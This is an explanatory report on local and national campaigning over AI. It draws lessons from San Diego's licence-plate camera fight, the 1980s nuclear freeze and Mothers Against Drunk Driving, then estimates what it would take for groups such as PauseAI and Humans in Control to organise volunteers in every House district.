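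In San Diego, the fight over surveillance has lasted most of a decade. The city agreed in 2016 to spend $30 million on streetlights that would gather data on traffic and parking. About 3,000 of them had cameras, which the police started using in 2018 without telling the public. Lilly Irani, a professor and former Google engineer, warned that the city was treating residents as "lab rats". Khalid Alexander, who worked with young Black men under police surveillance, helped organise community meetings (Abramsky, 2026, *San Diego's AI Battlefield Heats Up*). Privacy and immigrant groups formed the TRUST SD Coalition, and in 2020 the city switched the cameras off.

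The coalition then worked with the council on a law, passed in 2022, that requires council approval for each surveillance technology. City departments had a year to submit what they already used. They found hundreds of items and got none approved in time, so the council gave them three more years. In January 2024 it exempted police databases and fixed security cameras, according to KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024). It had also approved a new network of 500 streetlight cameras, this time with licence-plate readers from Flock Safety.

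But the law also made the council vote on the license plate cameras again every year. In December 2025 hundreds of people came to speak, most of them against the cameras, and the council kept them by 5 votes to 3 (KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025)). An attempt to cut the cameras' funding failed in June 2026. Stephen Whitburn changed sides that October because immigrants feared that federal agents were using the cameras. Raul Campillo also changed sides in November, after the news site Voice of San Diego revealed that police had used them to track one of their own officers and a victim of domestic violence whom nobody suspected of a crime.

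Whitburn was the fifth vote, a majority of the nine-member council. Campillo was the sixth, enough to override a veto under the rules described in KPBS's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (2026). The mayor, who had said in October that limiting the cameras would make life easier for criminals, announced he wouldn't veto the change. On November 16 the council voted 7 to 0 to end police use of the license plate readers, and Flock disconnected them that week, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by a member of the coalition.

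The hundreds of speakers in December had not been enough. Councilmembers already knew what the campaigners thought. A scandal and a federal immigration crackdown did more to change their votes. The coalition probably made its main contribution years earlier, when it won a law that put the question back on the agenda every year. When the scandal broke, the annual review was already due in December, so the council president only had to move it forward by a few weeks.

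The victory may not last. San Diego's police say the cameras helped solve 941 cases, and the city could bring them back if crime rises, as New Orleans did with facial recognition. Campaigns against one supplier can also leave the technology in place. Los Angeles police declined to renew their Flock contracts in July over privacy concerns, but by November they were preparing to install hundreds of license plate readers from a competitor, Axon (Los Angeles Times, *Santa Ana suspends its Flock license plate reader camera system*, 2026).

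### What a city can't inspect

A Cambridge health official could visit Harvard's laboratory and shut it down. San Francisco would find it harder to do the same to OpenAI, because the people who train its models work in the city but the computers they use may all be elsewhere. California law also probably prevents the city from writing its own rules for AI training.

Even a city with full legal power would have trouble protecting its residents from AI trained elsewhere, because a model trained in one place can be used, or cause damage, anywhere. If a hundred cities banned frontier training and one allowed it, people in all of them would face nearly the same risk of extinction. Restaurant smoking bans, by contrast, gave local diners cleaner air whatever other cities did, and each new city that joined protected more people. The comparison with smoking works much better for harm that happens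 where people use AI, such as a chatbot giving a child dangerous advice, because a city may be able to restrict sales or use within its limits.

Cambridge had a milder form of this problem. Its ordinance could not have stopped a dangerous microbe from escaping a laboratory in another state and spreading to Cambridge. Most of the country's protection came from the NIH, whose guidelines researchers had to follow to receive its funding. No government agency has comparable control over frontier AI through funding, because private investors pay for most of it. The NIH guidelines also came from outside the laboratories, whereas AI developers write their own safety plans under SB 53.

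The citizens' board would be easier to copy, because a council can appoint one without having any power over AI companies. Pull the Plug, the British protest group, wants assemblies whose decisions would be binding. Cambridge's board could only advise, but the council adopted almost everything it recommended. A member of Congress would also learn more about informed local opinion from a panel of residents who had spent months questioning experts than from a stack of form letters. Campaigners might not like the panel's conclusions, though. Cambridge's board heard both sides and recommended allowing the research, partly because the scientists in favour had the more polished argument. AI companies could have a similar advantage, since they can afford excellent witnesses.

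New York's GUARD Act, which covers the city's own use of AI, is the closest match to the surveillance laws. Such laws can protect residents from wrongful arrest, but they put little pressure on developers. Three years after San Francisco's ban, the facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed more than 3,100 American government agencies as customers.

It is harder to predict whether a city's AI law would spread to its state. Judging by the smoking research, this is more likely in Pennsylvania, New York and California, which have full-time legislatures, than in a state like Indiana, where the legislature meets for only a few months a year. Bloomington, Indiana's ban on superintelligence has the further disadvantage that the city can't enforce it. State policymakers in New York accepted smoking restrictions partly because restaurants had stayed open in cities that already had them, and an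 unenforceable ban can't provide that kind of reassurance. New York City's proposed rule on selling AI models could provide some, if it passes and companies comply.

Shipan and Volden also suggest, but did not test, that local laws are more likely to snowball when cities have limited power over a subject, because campaigners then see a local law as only a partial victory. That should apply to volunteers who want an international treaty, since no city could give them one. It applies less well to residents who only want to block a data center.

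State legislators may also decide to wait for Congress. A later study of smoking laws, by Pamela McCann with Shipan and Volden, found that national debate made states with less professional legislatures and weak health lobbies less likely to act, according to the USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?*. The researchers suspect that those legislators hoped Congress would handle the problem for them. If AI legislation follows the same pattern, the bills now before Congress could slow down some states even without becoming law.

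## How did earlier local campaigns become national ones?

Two American campaigns of the early 1980s started with local volunteers and reached Congress within about two years. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign won votes in hundreds of towns and several states but never got the agreement it wanted. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) won laws in one state after another, and by 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21. The most important difference was probably that states could act alone on most of what MADD asked for. Only the president could negotiate a freeze, and the Soviet Union had to agree to it.

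### From town meetings to Congress

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, spoke to peace groups that wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons. She suggested asking the Soviet Union to stop too, because most Americans would then agree with them. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published the following April, proposed an "immediate, mutual freeze on all further testing, production and deployment" of nuclear weapons (*The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*). Forsberg said the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral" (Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*). Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes her four-year plan, in which the campaign would win over peace groups, then large organisations, then the general public, and only then take the issue into elections.

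Randy Kehler, an organiser at a peace centre in western Massachusetts, had heard about a Senate proposal similar to the nuclear freeze and thought he could explain it to his neighbours. He and other volunteers collected enough signatures to put an advisory question on the November 1980 ballot. It passed in 59 of 62 towns, with 59% of the vote across three state senate districts. Ronald Reagan, who had promised a military build-up, narrowly carried the same area that day. Kehler describes the campaign in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*. He found that people would talk to a stranger at the door about something they were going to vote on. After the result, he phoned news organisations until three in the morning, but hardly any wanted the story.

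The press took notice in March 1982, when Vermont's town meetings voted on the freeze. Wittner says 159 of 180 towns backed it. Time's *In town meetings, citizens take a stand against nuclear arms* gives 161 of 192, and The Burlington Free Press (1982) had counted 129 by the next morning. The early count may have been incomplete, but the freeze won easily on all three figures. The small town of Pittsfield supported it 43 to 2, while Franklin rejected it 113 to 11. That month Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution in Congress. The campaign's first annual budget had been about $40,000, but now people were phoning to ask where to send cheques, and new groups were forming faster than Kehler's office could list them.

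On June 12 a crowd marched to Central Park in New York. Police estimated its size at over 750,000 by mid-afternoon and a million by the end of the day, according to the Arms Control Association. The Michigan Daily (1982) reported estimates from 500,000 to a million.

That autumn about a third of the American electorate had the chance to vote on a freeze. Wittner counts victories in nine of ten states and in all but three of the 37 cities and counties that voted. The political scientist Austin Ranney compiled the state results in an article that a White House aide kept on file (Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze (5 of 16)*). His totals for nine states and the District of Columbia add up to about 9.9 million votes for the freeze and 7 million against, or 58% in favour. Support ranged from 76% in Wisconsin to 41% in Arizona, and California passed it with 52%. (Ranney lists the measure in the tenth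 state, Montana, as a vote against basing a new missile there.)

The nuclear freeze was popular, but there is little sign that it brought people to the polls. Average turnout on the freeze measures was 37.6%, compared with 40.2% for all the major referendums that year. Voters in western Massachusetts had already backed both a freeze and a president who opposed one. AI campaigners also have difficulty making their issue a priority for voters.

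### A vote that cost members nothing

A freeze resolution came within a vote or two of passing the House in August 1982. In May 1983 the House passed one by almost two to one, but it was non-binding. Later that month the same House voted for the MX, a large new nuclear missile. Furious campaigners used the name "freeze phonies" for members who had voted for both. Kehler guessed that fewer than a hundred of the resolution's supporters, and perhaps only fifty, thought a freeze was a good idea. The rest could vote for it to please their constituents, since it had no binding effect.

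His guess is only one disappointed organiser's opinion, but the MX vote gives it some support. It is also a warning for Max Blair, who has asked his congressman in Pittsburgh for a non-binding resolution in favour of an AI treaty. A member could vote for that resolution and then support every measure that speeds up AI development, so the coalition would learn more from the member's vote on a bill that spends money or limits companies.

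Kehler also thought the campaign had gone to Congress too early. Its organisers had wanted to build support across the country first, but he and Forsberg felt they couldn't turn Kennedy down. Later, campaigners began splitting the freeze into smaller proposals that Congress might accept. Kehler thought this was a job for lobbyists, and that a citizens' movement should keep asking for what it really wanted.

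The Republican-controlled Senate rejected the freeze. The Democrats put it in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won re-election and never negotiated one. By then more than 370 city councils and at least one house of 23 state legislatures had endorsed it. In 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace group.

### Did the freeze change Reagan's policy?

The White House took the campaign seriously. David Gergen, its communications director, recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, led a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies to campaign against the freeze. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the movement, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. Kehler says opponents on city councils then repeated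 the accusation when volunteers brought them freeze resolutions. The Arms Control Association's review of historian Henry Richard Maar's book *Freeze!* says declassified memos also show officials worrying about the movement's grassroots strength.

Wittner believes this pressure changed what Reagan said and then what he did. In April 1982, shortly after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner quotes the conservative activist Terry Dolan's complaint that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration".

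For the later treaties, Wittner's argument depends heavily on Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. Gorbachev met leaders of the Western peace movement, including freeze campaigners, and said their ideas had influenced him. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests for a time and agreed to remove medium-range missiles from Europe. This is good evidence that the wider peace movement influenced Gorbachev, but American town meetings were only one part of that movement. Wittner also thinks protest influenced the 1981 American debate over missiles in Europe (*The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*). That debate came before the Vermont votes, so European demonstrators probably deserve most of the credit.

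In *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*, Jon Peterson (2011) says he thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit. He points out that Reagan, then an actor, had supported abolishing atomic weapons in 1945, and that his arms build-up continued despite the protests. In Peterson's account, the White House was mainly worried about losing religious voters and tried to use abortion and school prayer to separate them from the secular activists who ran the campaign. The movement had lost much of its force before the 1984 election, and the big arms agreements came after that.

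*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan administration changed how it presented arms control more than it changed its goals. In its account, officials responded to the backlash by redefining "strategic stability", the idea that neither side should have a reason to strike first, so that it justified their existing plans. Campaigners who heard only the new language could easily have overestimated how much the policy had changed.

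Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who took part in the freeze movement as a student, makes a narrower claim than Wittner. The administration had wanted to modernise its nuclear weapons before holding talks with the Soviet Union. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), Knopf finds that the movement made the administration start talks earlier and work faster on its own proposals, but that protesters had little influence on the details once serious negotiations began. His earlier statistical study, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War.

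This is the most convincing of the accounts. It explains why officials were so worried in 1982 and why no freeze followed, and it doesn't depend on protesters having written the treaties that Gorbachev signed years later with Reagan and George H.W. Bush. The campaign may also have won smaller victories in Congress. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credits it with encouraging Congress to hold up money for the MX missile in December 1982, though the House voted for the missile the following May.

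Starting talks may also have weakened the movement. David Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that protest fades when the government seems able to manage the problem, even if it hasn't solved it. Reagan resumed talks and softened his language, and in March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Kehler thought the shield was a joke until he saw polls in which most people supported it, in some cases almost as many as had supported the freeze. If AI companies or governments announced a safety institute or a round of talks, some supporters of a pause would probably decide that the problem was being managed.

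### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

In May 1980 a driver with earlier drunk-driving convictions hit and killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner in California and drove away. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison but let him serve the time in a work camp and a halfway house, according to vLex's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving*. Cari's mother, Candy, founded MADD that year with a small group of women. The group campaigned for heavier penalties and for police and courts to take the crime more seriously.

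Other bereaved relatives and injured people set up MADD chapters where they lived. There were about 100 chapters by the end of 1982 and 320 by 1985, according to EBSCO's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)*. Members told legislators and reporters what had happened to their families. NCJRS's *Chapter 12 Drunk Driving*, a training text on helping crime victims, says that many Americans had thought of drunk-driving deaths as unfortunate accidents, and that MADD and similar groups gave the victims "names and faces".

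Volunteers also sat in courtrooms and recorded how judges and prosecutors dealt with drunk drivers. MADD still monitors courts, and says the aim is to make sentencing consistent. In a study of courts in Maine published in 1992, David Shinar found more convictions and stiffer sentences in the cases that volunteers monitored. The monitors hadn't chosen cases at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. The work suited local groups because it took patience more than expertise, and there were new cases every week.

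States could act against drunk driving on their own. In 1981 California introduced a fine and a minimum prison term for drunk drivers, according to Excelsior. By MADD's own count, 129 new laws against drunk driving had passed by 1983. MADD's first national success came within two years of its founding, when Reagan signed a bill that reserved some highway money for work against drunk driving (The Vindicator's *MADD marks 25 years of saving lives on U.S. highways*). In 1982 he also appointed a commission on drunk driving and invited MADD to take part, while that year the White House was organising speakers to attack the nuclear freeze.

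The best-known federal law followed in July 1984. The Constitution leaves the states broad power over alcohol, so Congress used highway funding to press them to ban people under 21 from buying alcohol or possessing it in public. From late 1986, a state that refused would lose 5% of its main federal highway funds for a year, and 10% in later years. State legislators who didn't care about drunk driving still had to justify losing road money if they opposed the ban. South Dakota sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 1987, and the last state complied in 1988.

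MADD wasn't solely responsible for these laws. A victims' group called Remove Intoxicated Drivers had started in New York two years earlier, and some states had begun raising their drinking ages in the late 1970s. The federal road safety agency supported the campaigners and gave them statistics on deaths, whereas the freeze campaign never had an ally inside the government. Still, MADD's hundreds of chapters and its victims' testimony must have made the subject much harder for legislators to ignore.

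### Why did the deaths fall?

Alcohol-related traffic deaths fell by about 20% in MADD's first five years and by roughly half by 2015, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors that credits MADD with much of the improvement. At its 25th anniversary in 2005, MADD claimed to have helped save 300,000 lives (Lawrence Journal-World's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving celebrates its 25th anniversary*), or an average of 12,000 a year. Drunk driving killed more than 70 people a day in 1980, or about 25,500 a year, and the number fell gradually. Reaching 300,000 therefore requires assuming that deaths would otherwise have risen as people drove more. The figure covers the whole decline in drunk driving and doesn't show how much of that decline MADD caused.

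Other changes may also have reduced drunk-driving deaths. Cars became safer, more people wore seat belts, the large generation born after the Second World War grew out of its most dangerous driving years, and Americans began to drink less. Safer cars and seat belts can't be the whole explanation, because they also protect people in crashes that don't involve alcohol, and the share of traffic deaths involving alcohol fell as well as the number, according to an account in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. The same account reports that drunk-driving arrests rose sharply in the early 1980s, as MADD had been asking. But an ageing population that drank less could also have reduced alcohol's share of the deaths.

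Researchers also dispute the effect of the laws. Many studies find that a drinking age of 21 saves young people's lives. But Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum found in a 2009 paper that most of the apparent benefit came from states that had raised the age before the federal government pressured them. States that changed their laws to keep their highway money saw little improvement. In 1996 Christopher Ruhm compared state policies while trying to account for grassroots campaigns, other safety laws and the economy. He found that most of the alcohol laws he examined had little or no effect on deaths, though higher beer taxes seemed to reduce them.

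If Ruhm is right, MADD may have saved more lives by changing what people thought of drunk driving than by changing the law. This would be hard to test, because the campaign, the new laws and the extra arrests all came at about the same time. The evidence that MADD helped get laws passed is stronger than the evidence that those laws caused the fall in deaths.

### What AI campaigns have in common with them

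A demand for an AI treaty looks much like the freeze. Demands that companies pay for harm or protect children look more like MADD's.

| | Nuclear freeze | Drunk driving | AI treaty | AI liability and child safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Few recent ones | Yes, across the country | None yet from extinction | Some |
| Simple request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Simple aim, complicated laws |
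| States can act one by one | Only with resolutions | Yes | Only with resolutions | Yes, unless Congress overrides them |
| Organised opposition | White House and conservative groups | Some alcohol businesses | AI companies and their investors | AI companies, though some support milder laws |
| A foreign rival must agree | Soviet Union | No | China | No |

Comparing two campaigns can't show which of these conditions mattered most, because several differed at once. But a simple request can't explain the different results, because both campaigns made one. Strong opposition doesn't seem to be decisive either. Tobacco companies fought harder than anyone who opposed MADD, but smoking restrictions still spread because towns could pass them without the industry's consent.

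The freeze had very little local opposition. Reporters told Kehler that they couldn't find local people to argue against it. Kehler didn't think this was because the vote had no legal force, since utilities had outspent their opponents ten to one in a non-binding vote on a nuclear power plant. But the utilities had a plant to protect, while no business in western Massachusetts stood to lose much from a town's opinion on Soviet missiles. An easy victory on a council resolution about superintelligence may likewise show that AI companies didn't think it worth fighting.

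The biggest obstacle to a treaty is probably that a rival has to agree to it. Opponents of the freeze said the Soviet Union was ahead, so stopping would leave the United States permanently behind. AI companies make a similar argument about China. Forsberg answered that both sides would stop together and could check on each other, and an AI treaty campaign has to give the same answer. Checking may be harder for AI. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a picture of a data center doesn't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or storing hospital records.

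Even with China's agreement, a city couldn't do much about a treaty directly. Meyer notes that state and local officials have "no access to the levers" of nuclear policy. Reagan's officials learned from local votes that the public was worried, and Knopf's evidence suggests this helped bring the talks forward. Treaty campaigners in Pittsburgh or Seattle could reasonably aim for the same effect. They could press the president to start negotiations and members of Congress to fund preparations, but they shouldn't expect to influence what the negotiators agree.

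Meyer also finds that nuclear protests grow when experts disagree publicly and the losing side turns to the public for help. Something like this has happened with AI since 2023, as insiders who had worked quietly on policy, and later former employees of the companies, began to speak out. Alarming events also helped both movements grow. People joked that the freeze campaign doubled in size whenever Reagan spoke, and PauseAI's sign-ups doubled after the break-in at Hugging Face. But a group can't control when the next alarming event comes or how long people stay interested.

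Child-safety campaigners already have advantages much closer to MADD's. Maria Raine, the mother who is suing OpenAI, can tell a legislator about a particular child and ask for a particular change, such as the alerts to parents in California's SB 1119. Another state can copy that law without an agreement with China. Local groups could do a version of court monitoring by having adult volunteers test whether chatbots meet such requirements and report the failures. Campaigns for liability laws have similar advantages, because an injured person is a good witness and state courts already deal with harmful products. But a liability law is harder to explain than a drinking age. Legislators have to decide what a company should have foreseen and who can sue, and industry lawyers can negotiate over both decisions.

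The federal government could also push states toward weaker laws. In 1984 Congress used highway money to make states adopt a stricter law, whereas President Trump's December 2025 order threatens some states' broadband money if their AI laws are too strict. MADD could use a victory in one state as an argument in the next and then ask Congress to bring in the rest, but an AI group might win laws in several states only for Congress to override them all.

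People who worry mainly about extinction can win demands like MADD's more easily, but those demands give them less of what they want. A law on chatbots and children does little to stop a company from training a dangerous model. Groups that support such a law mainly to build influence should say so, or parents may reasonably feel used when they find out. Time is also a problem, because some AI campaigners think superintelligence could arrive sooner than a campaign like MADD's could finish. MADD's most famous law came four years after Cari Lightner's death, and the last state took another four years to comply.

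## Can the city model be copied across a country?

Running a group like Max Blair's in every House district would take only about as many hours a week as a few dozen full-time employees work. It would be much harder to find someone in each district to start a group, and someone else to take over when that person stops. No American AI group is known to have come close to covering every district. Citizens' Climate Lobby, a volunteer climate organisation, nearly covers them all, but Congress has still not passed the law it wants.

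### Chapters, coalitions and existing associations

A campaign can spread from one city to others if a central organisation sets up chapters, independent groups work from a shared handbook, or campaigners persuade associations that already have branches across the country to take up the issue.

The political scientist Theda Skocpol studied the largest voluntary associations in American history, those that had ever enrolled at least 1% of the country's adults, or 1% of its men or women if the group was limited to one sex. In *Diminished Democracy* (2003) she shows that most of them were federations, with local branches, state organisations and a national body, much like American government. Members elected their officers and paid dues that supported every level, and someone who ran a local branch well could go on to lead the state organisation. From the 1960s, new national groups were increasingly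 set up without branches. They hired professionals in Washington and raised money by post, which left members with little to do besides send cheques.

PauseAI is trying to build something closer to the older kind. Each national chapter adopts a common set of values, public positions and rules of conduct, and otherwise runs its own work. The central organisation licenses the name and can withdraw it. It also helps with costs, and offers to reimburse people starting a national group for a launch event (PauseAI's *National groups*). In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans a new local group's first event with people in the city and travels there to help. The group then joins a monthly call, and the national chapter tries to keep it going if its leader leaves.

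Hahrie Han's *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) helps explain why some chapters do better than others. Han, a political scientist, studied two national associations, one for environmentalists and one for doctors, and compared chapters that had many active members with less active chapters in similar places. Some leaders of the less active chapters were what she calls lone wolves, who learned the subject thoroughly and did most of the work themselves. Others concentrated on mobilising, which means getting as many people as possible to do something easy, such as signing a petition. The most active chapters mobilised people too, but they also organised them by training members, giving them real responsibility and helping them get to know one another.

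By this standard Blair is a lone wolf. Working alone has gone well for him so far, since he had regular contact with a congressman's staff within months. But a lone wolf has nobody ready to take over, and he can't easily show a congressman that other constituents care. If one person in each of the 435 House districts copied Blair exactly, each might be on good terms with an aide, but none would have a local group behind them.

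Humans in Control calls its structure of paid staff and volunteer team leaders a "snowflake", a model that Barack Obama's presidential campaigns made well known. His 2012 campaign had about 2.2 million volunteers, but it also had thousands of paid staff and a fixed end date, election day. PauseAI relies on a similar idea, that organisers should train the next organisers, and has some encouraging examples. PauseAI UK trained about 60 volunteers at a conference in London in June 2025, and one of them, Didier Coeurnelle, started and funded the next conference, in Brussels. Within weeks, people who had attended the Brussels conference founded a Belgian chapter. However, the organisations picked these examples themselves, and they don't say how many of the people they trained did nothing afterwards.

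A handbook costs much less than a chapter system, and nobody needs permission to use it. In *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives*, Blair lists his mistakes and offers his strategy document to anyone who asks. Tactics also spread when organisers meet. According to a summary of *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, local organisers described recruiting at festivals and following up repeatedly with representatives, and others planned to copy them. But no one is responsible for checking whether the copies work or replacing a leader who gives up.

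Some associations already have branches across the country. The League of Women Voters has around 750 state and local Leagues, so it could reach far more of the country than any AI group. But the League takes positions only after its members have studied an issue and agreed, and it expects its branches to keep to those positions, so the Pittsburgh branch can't campaign for whatever treaty Blair prefers. If the national League adopted a position on AI, hundreds of branches could act on it, though this would probably take years, and members would have to divide their time between AI and voting rights.

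The message also has to suit the association. PauseAI gives local organisers a sample letter to climate groups that compares AI companies with fossil fuel companies and mentions the energy used to train AI models. This letter might appeal to a climate group, but it would be a poor way to approach a conservative church.

| | Chapters | Independent coalitions | Existing associations |
|---|---|---|---|
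| Example | PauseAI, Humans in Control | Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition | League of Women Voters |
| What limits growth | Paid staff and training | People willing to start one | The association's own procedures |
| Who decides the message | Mostly the central organisation | The local members | The association's members |
| If the local leader leaves | The centre can look for a replacement | The coalition may well end | The branch continues but may drop AI |

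### Two campaigns that covered the country

Indivisible shows how fast a handbook can spread. In December 2016, former congressional staff led by Ezra Levin and Leah Greenberg published an online guide to resisting President Trump's agenda by forming small local groups and pressing only their own representative and senators. By Indivisible's own count, about 3,800 groups had registered by the first week after Trump's inauguration. The total later reached nearly 6,000, with at least two in every House district.

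No AI group could expect this just by publishing a better guide. Almost 66 million people had voted for Hillary Clinton over Trump, and many of them were desperate for something to do, so the guide gave them a method. AI, by contrast, was still a low priority for most voters even after the alarming news of September 2026. A shared handbook would be most useful right after an event that made many more people want to act, so it makes sense to write one beforehand.

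The number of registered groups is also weak evidence of how many lasted. Anyone could register a group online, and many of the groups later became inactive. Skocpol, who followed local groups in several states, argued that the national organisation that grew out of the guide spent too much on its professional staff and too little on connecting the groups to each other.

Citizens' Climate Lobby is a closer comparison because its volunteers do much the same work as Blair. Since 2007 it has built more than 400 American chapters, organised largely by congressional district. Volunteers meet their representatives, stay polite to both parties and ask for a fee on carbon emissions that would be returned to households. A bill to do this gained more than 80 co-sponsors in the House in 2019 and 2020, only one of them a Republican, but never came to a vote. When Congress did pass a major climate law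 in 2022, it relied on subsidies instead.

So volunteers can cover most of the country and keep working for years. They also seem able to win some support, judging by the bill's co-sponsors, though many of those Democrats might have backed a climate bill anyway. But the organisation took over a decade to get that far, and many AI campaigners think they have less time.

### What 435 groups would take

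Blair spends two to six hours a week on the Pittsburgh coalition. At that rate, running a similar group in each of the 435 House districts would take 870 to 2,610 volunteer hours a week, or about 22 to 65 people working 40-hour weeks. PauseAI US expects the volunteers who lead its local groups to spend five to ten hours a week, and wants them to know something about AI governance.

Both figures leave out the other members, who would make calls and come to meetings. PauseAI's guide uses a team of ten as an example target. The last row of the table assumes each of the ten gives two hours a week.

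| Each district has | Hours a week per district | Hours a week in all | Full-time equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organiser like Blair | 2–6 | 870–2,610 | 22–65 |
| One PauseAI US group leader | 5–10 | 2,175–4,350 | 54–109 |
| That leader and ten volunteers | 25–30 | 10,875–13,050 | 272–326 |

Even the largest figure is small for a country of more than 340 million people. But the full-time equivalents are misleading, because a campaign needs a different person living in each district. Hiring 65 people in Washington wouldn't get the same result.

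Some leaders will also leave. PauseAI says several of its early groups were so small that they could end when one or two people moved away or became busy, and that some did. If a third of leaders left each year, a campaign with 435 groups would have to find and train 145 new leaders a year, or nearly three a week, to stay the same size.

Suppose paid organisers did this finding and training, and each could look after 15 groups and cost $100,000 a year, including travel. The country would need 29 organisers, costing $2.9 million a year. This is a guess, and if each organiser could manage only eight groups, the cost would nearly double. For comparison, PauseAI says it ran its whole international operation on less than $600,000 in its first three years.

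Some districts would also have no volunteers. If 435 suitable people were spread across the districts at random, some districts would get two or three and about 160 would get none. It would take about 1,300 people to leave only 22 or so districts empty. Real volunteers are probably more concentrated, in university towns and places with many technology workers. The people who marched in San Francisco in March 2026 were mostly men and nearly all white, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. A movement that recruits mainly through its members' friends will have trouble reaching a farming district in Nebraska. Humans in Control is specifically looking for students, parents and people in smaller cities and rural areas, which suggests that it is aware of this gap in recruitment.

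A campaign can start without a group in every district, and one group can cover several districts in a large metropolitan area. A campaign to influence a particular bill could begin in the districts of the committee members considering it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, for example, has about 54 members, so running a group like Blair's in each of their districts would take 108 to 324 volunteer hours a week. Some of those districts would have no volunteer, but a paid organiser could spend a month in each of the most important ones.

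### What the groups have now

PauseAI said in a June 2026 fundraising appeal that it had more than 15 national groups, that about 200 people a month were applying to help, and that newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in. In its undated guide for local organisers, it also mentions volunteers in dozens of cities around the world. The French chapter is the strongest, with more than 100 paying members and its own paid staff, and it started ten local groups in about six months. The German chapter says it has briefed more than 40 members of the national parliament.

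Most of this doesn't help with the House of Representatives, because the chapters PauseAI describes in most detail are in Europe and PauseAI US is a separate organisation. PauseAI said in June that its funds would last only until October, and that it needed $300,000 a year just to keep its central team. It would hire two more regional organisers with about $1 million, or five with $3.5 million. Maxime Fournes, who leads the international organisation, wrote that he was more than 80% confident it could build a large and effective movement in under two years with ten times its resources. PauseAI's record is impressive for what it cost, but running 15 national groups cheaply isn't much evidence that it could run 150, since the most determined volunteers tend to join first.

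Humans in Control has formed volunteer teams and held presentations in several states, but its announcement doesn't include a budget or chapter count. The group planned a national day of presentations, called "AI Reality Check", for November 14. For now, it mostly recruits volunteers and trains them to lead, and it intends to do more with candidates as the 2028 campaigns develop.

Its plan partly avoids the need for volunteers across the country, because an organisation that wants to influence presidential candidates can concentrate on a few states with early primaries, where a modest number of volunteers may get unusual attention. Volunteers elsewhere can help remotely. A president can also do more about a treaty than any representative can. But a candidate can easily give a voter in New Hampshire a reassuring answer and forget it by 2029. Volunteers would need to ask every serious candidate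 the same question, record the answers, and stay organised enough after the election to remind the winner.

Humans in Control is unusually frank about how this could fail. Its local groups might grow too slowly to matter in 2028. People who worry about jobs or scams might not want to campaign about losing control of AI, and volunteers might promote policies that don't reduce the risks the organisation cares about. It plans to deal with the last problem through training and agreements with volunteers. It also argues that trained leaders and local relationships would still be useful if the political situation changed, which seems right as long as the volunteer teams last.

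### The PauseAI split

PauseAI's international organisation, often called PauseAI Global, and PauseAI US had separate leaders but nearly the same name. In 2026 PauseAI Global formally withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, had often publicly condemned people who work at AI companies or are friendly with them.

PauseAI Global said it was right to point out harmful actions but wrong to attack people's character. It considered such attacks incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence, according to comments quoting its statement under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. It also thought a movement that relied on shaming people would never become broad, and it wanted to make it easy for people in AI safety to change their minds about a pause.

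Elmore strongly disagrees. "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them," she wrote, and there was no right way to say so because the people she was criticising did not want to hear it. As one commenter summarises her argument, the world is in an emergency and polite criticism is too easy to ignore. An angry confrontation may be the first step in changing someone's mind, and public criticism brings in donations and volunteers.

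Commenters were divided, and some disliked both positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI Global's place he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change the organisation's name, though he did not endorse all its reasons. Others pointed out that a campaign against AI companies has to be able to say whether the companies' leaders can be trusted. Commenters also argued over Elmore's suggestion that AI developers might face something like the Nuremberg trials. One said that asking for a trial is the opposite of asking for violence. Another replied that people who expect punishment have less reason to stop what they are doing.

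PauseAI Global's rule seems too broad, because a voter deciding whether to trust a company's safety promises has good reason to ask whether its chief executive has broken earlier ones. But the organisation had a legitimate worry, since a volunteer who introduces herself to a congressional aide as a member of PauseAI may have to answer for something Elmore posted that morning. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* argued that each organisation's reputation would affect the other's regardless of their legal status, and that only a change of name could prevent this.

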